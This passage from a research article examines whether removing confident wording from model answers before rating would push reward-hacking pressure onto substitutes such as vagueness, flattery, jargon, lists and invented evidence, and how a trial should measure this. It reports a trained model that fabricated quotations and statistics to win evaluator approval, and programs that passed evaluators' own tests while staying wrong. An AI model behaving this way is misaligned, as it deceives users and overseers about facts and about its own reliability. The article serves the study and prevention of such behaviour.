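| Subtle errors about cause and effect | Nothing, even if an editor rewrote each step plainly |
| Programs that passed the evaluators' own tests | Nothing |
| Programs with fewer helper functions and more complex logic | Nothing |
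| Fewer of the obvious bugs that evaluators look for first | Nothing |

In one example about open-access publishing, the model began its answer with "I think" and chose the same wrong option both before and after training. After training, it supported that option with invented quotations full of economic figures, and an evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." Stripping would delete "I think" from both answers and might delete a claim to have found the quotation in the passage, but it would leave the quotations and their figures. In programs, there would be almost nothing to delete except a comment such as "tested and working."

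The experiment didn't measure confident wording, so it can't show how much that wording added to these effects. It does show that raters under time pressure can approve many wrong answers for reasons that would remain after claims of confidence and correctness were removed. Giving raters more time, or displaying each quotation beside its source, would address those reasons more directly.

### Likely substitutes

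In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly reward models and model judges favor five surface features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite them again without it, so that both versions were the model's rewrites. People compared 100 pairs for each feature, with three judgments per pair. Four reward models and three model judges compared the same pairs.

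Models preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of cases and the wordier version in 60.1%. People liked lists too, so reward models and people disagreed about them in only about 15% of pairs. They disagreed about jargon and vagueness in more than half of pairs. The model judges chose flattering answers 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose them about half the time.

Across all five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. Reward models can therefore favor features that people slightly dislike, and hiding confident wording from raters won't prevent this. A separate audit cited by Lamparth and colleagues examined the reward model from their length experiment. The reward model rewarded 10 of 17 candidate features that a strong model judge disfavored, including triple spaces between words, invented supporting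 details and a made-up quotation from a named official. According to the audit, a policy won't necessarily learn everything its reward model favors.

Vagueness is an especially likely substitute for a hedge. Suppose a model isn't sure whether a writer moved to Paris in 1950. A rater who sees "I think she moved to Paris in 1950" may give some credit for caution. If an editor deletes "I think" and the claim is wrong, the rater sees an ordinary mistake. "She later spent time in Europe" is safer because it is more likely to be true and harder to refute. Removing hedges could therefore lead the model to replace an honest warning with a statement too general to be useful, which the editor would leave in place because it contains no hedge.

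Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the biases by fine-tuning reward models on new pairs in which the rejected answer had the unwanted feature. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with most of the improvement in vagueness and jargon. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, because the reward models had not rewarded these features more than people did, so the correction went too far. Training against several biases at once improved results for length, jargon and vagueness. These tests used fixed pairs and did not train a policy, so they don't show whether the corrections would have moved pressure to other features.

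### When a partial remedy still helps

Stripping can be worthwhile even if some of the pressure moves. "Contaminated success" covers this case, in which quality improves although another spurious feature changes. A developer then has to compare the harm done by confident wording with the harm done by its replacement, and ask which is easier to detect:

| Substitute | Main harm | How to detect it |
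|---|---|---|
| Lists and headings | Choppy answers | A program can count them |
| Length | Wasted time, and some unearned trust | A program can count words |
| Flattery | Support for a user's mistakes | Compare answers to users with opposite views |
| Jargon | Answers that are harder to follow and check | Word lists find some of it |
| Vagueness | Less useful answers and hidden ignorance | A reader has to look for missing specifics |
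| Invented evidence | False beliefs that seem well supported | Someone has to look up the source |

Users would probably benefit if a model replaced "I'm absolutely certain" with a bulleted list, since a list tells them little about whether the answer is right. Invented statistics would be a harmful replacement, because a false figure misleads people about the facts as well as about the model's confidence. The evidence doesn't show which replacement is more likely.

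If the pressure moves to another feature that is easy to count, a developer could correct for that feature too. But the length experiment shows the danger of correcting one feature at a time, and correcting several together may work better. If a length penalty makes a model overconfident because confident wording earns reward, then removing that wording while applying the penalty should prevent the shift toward overconfidence.

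### What a trial has to measure

A trial of stripping should start from one reference model and train two policies, one on ratings of the original answers and one on ratings of stripped copies. The reward model has to read stripped text throughout the second run. The main comparison should use the same β, and a further comparison at the same KL divergence would show whether stripping gave other features more room to grow. Both policies then answer new questions, and the testers examine those answers without removing anything:

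| Measurement | Problem it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on open questions, according to an answer key or experts without a time limit | A loss that multiple-choice tests miss |
| How often answers with strengtheners, hedges and plain statements are right | Wording that no longer tells users which answers to check |
| False approvals by time-limited raters who see the full answers | Persuasion by other means |
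| Length, lists, jargon, flattery, vagueness and unsupported quotations or figures | Pressure that has moved to another feature |

Testers should report the number of hedges as well as their accuracy. A model that hedges only once in a thousand answers might hedge accurately and still leave users without warnings. Testers should also compare answers to the same question, because an average over all questions can hide the differences that training acts on.

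Whoever judges quality should be independent of the reward model, or the trial will count the reward model's mistakes as improvements. Reading a few examples isn't enough either, because convincing errors can mislead developers too, as Wen and colleagues point out.

The trial would need several training runs for each condition. In the length experiment, trivia accuracy under the strongest penalty had a 95% confidence interval from 29% to 52%. Each test had 1,000 questions, so the choice of questions alone would give a range of only about three points either way. Most of the uncertainty came from differences between runs, so adding runs would narrow the interval much more than adding questions.

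Lamparth and colleagues recommend repeating such a test with at least two reference models from different families, because the same correction can help one model and harm another. They also advise researchers to name the features they tracked and to claim only that they found no substitution among those features. If researchers tracked only length and flattery, for example, they could not rule out a rise in invented quotations.
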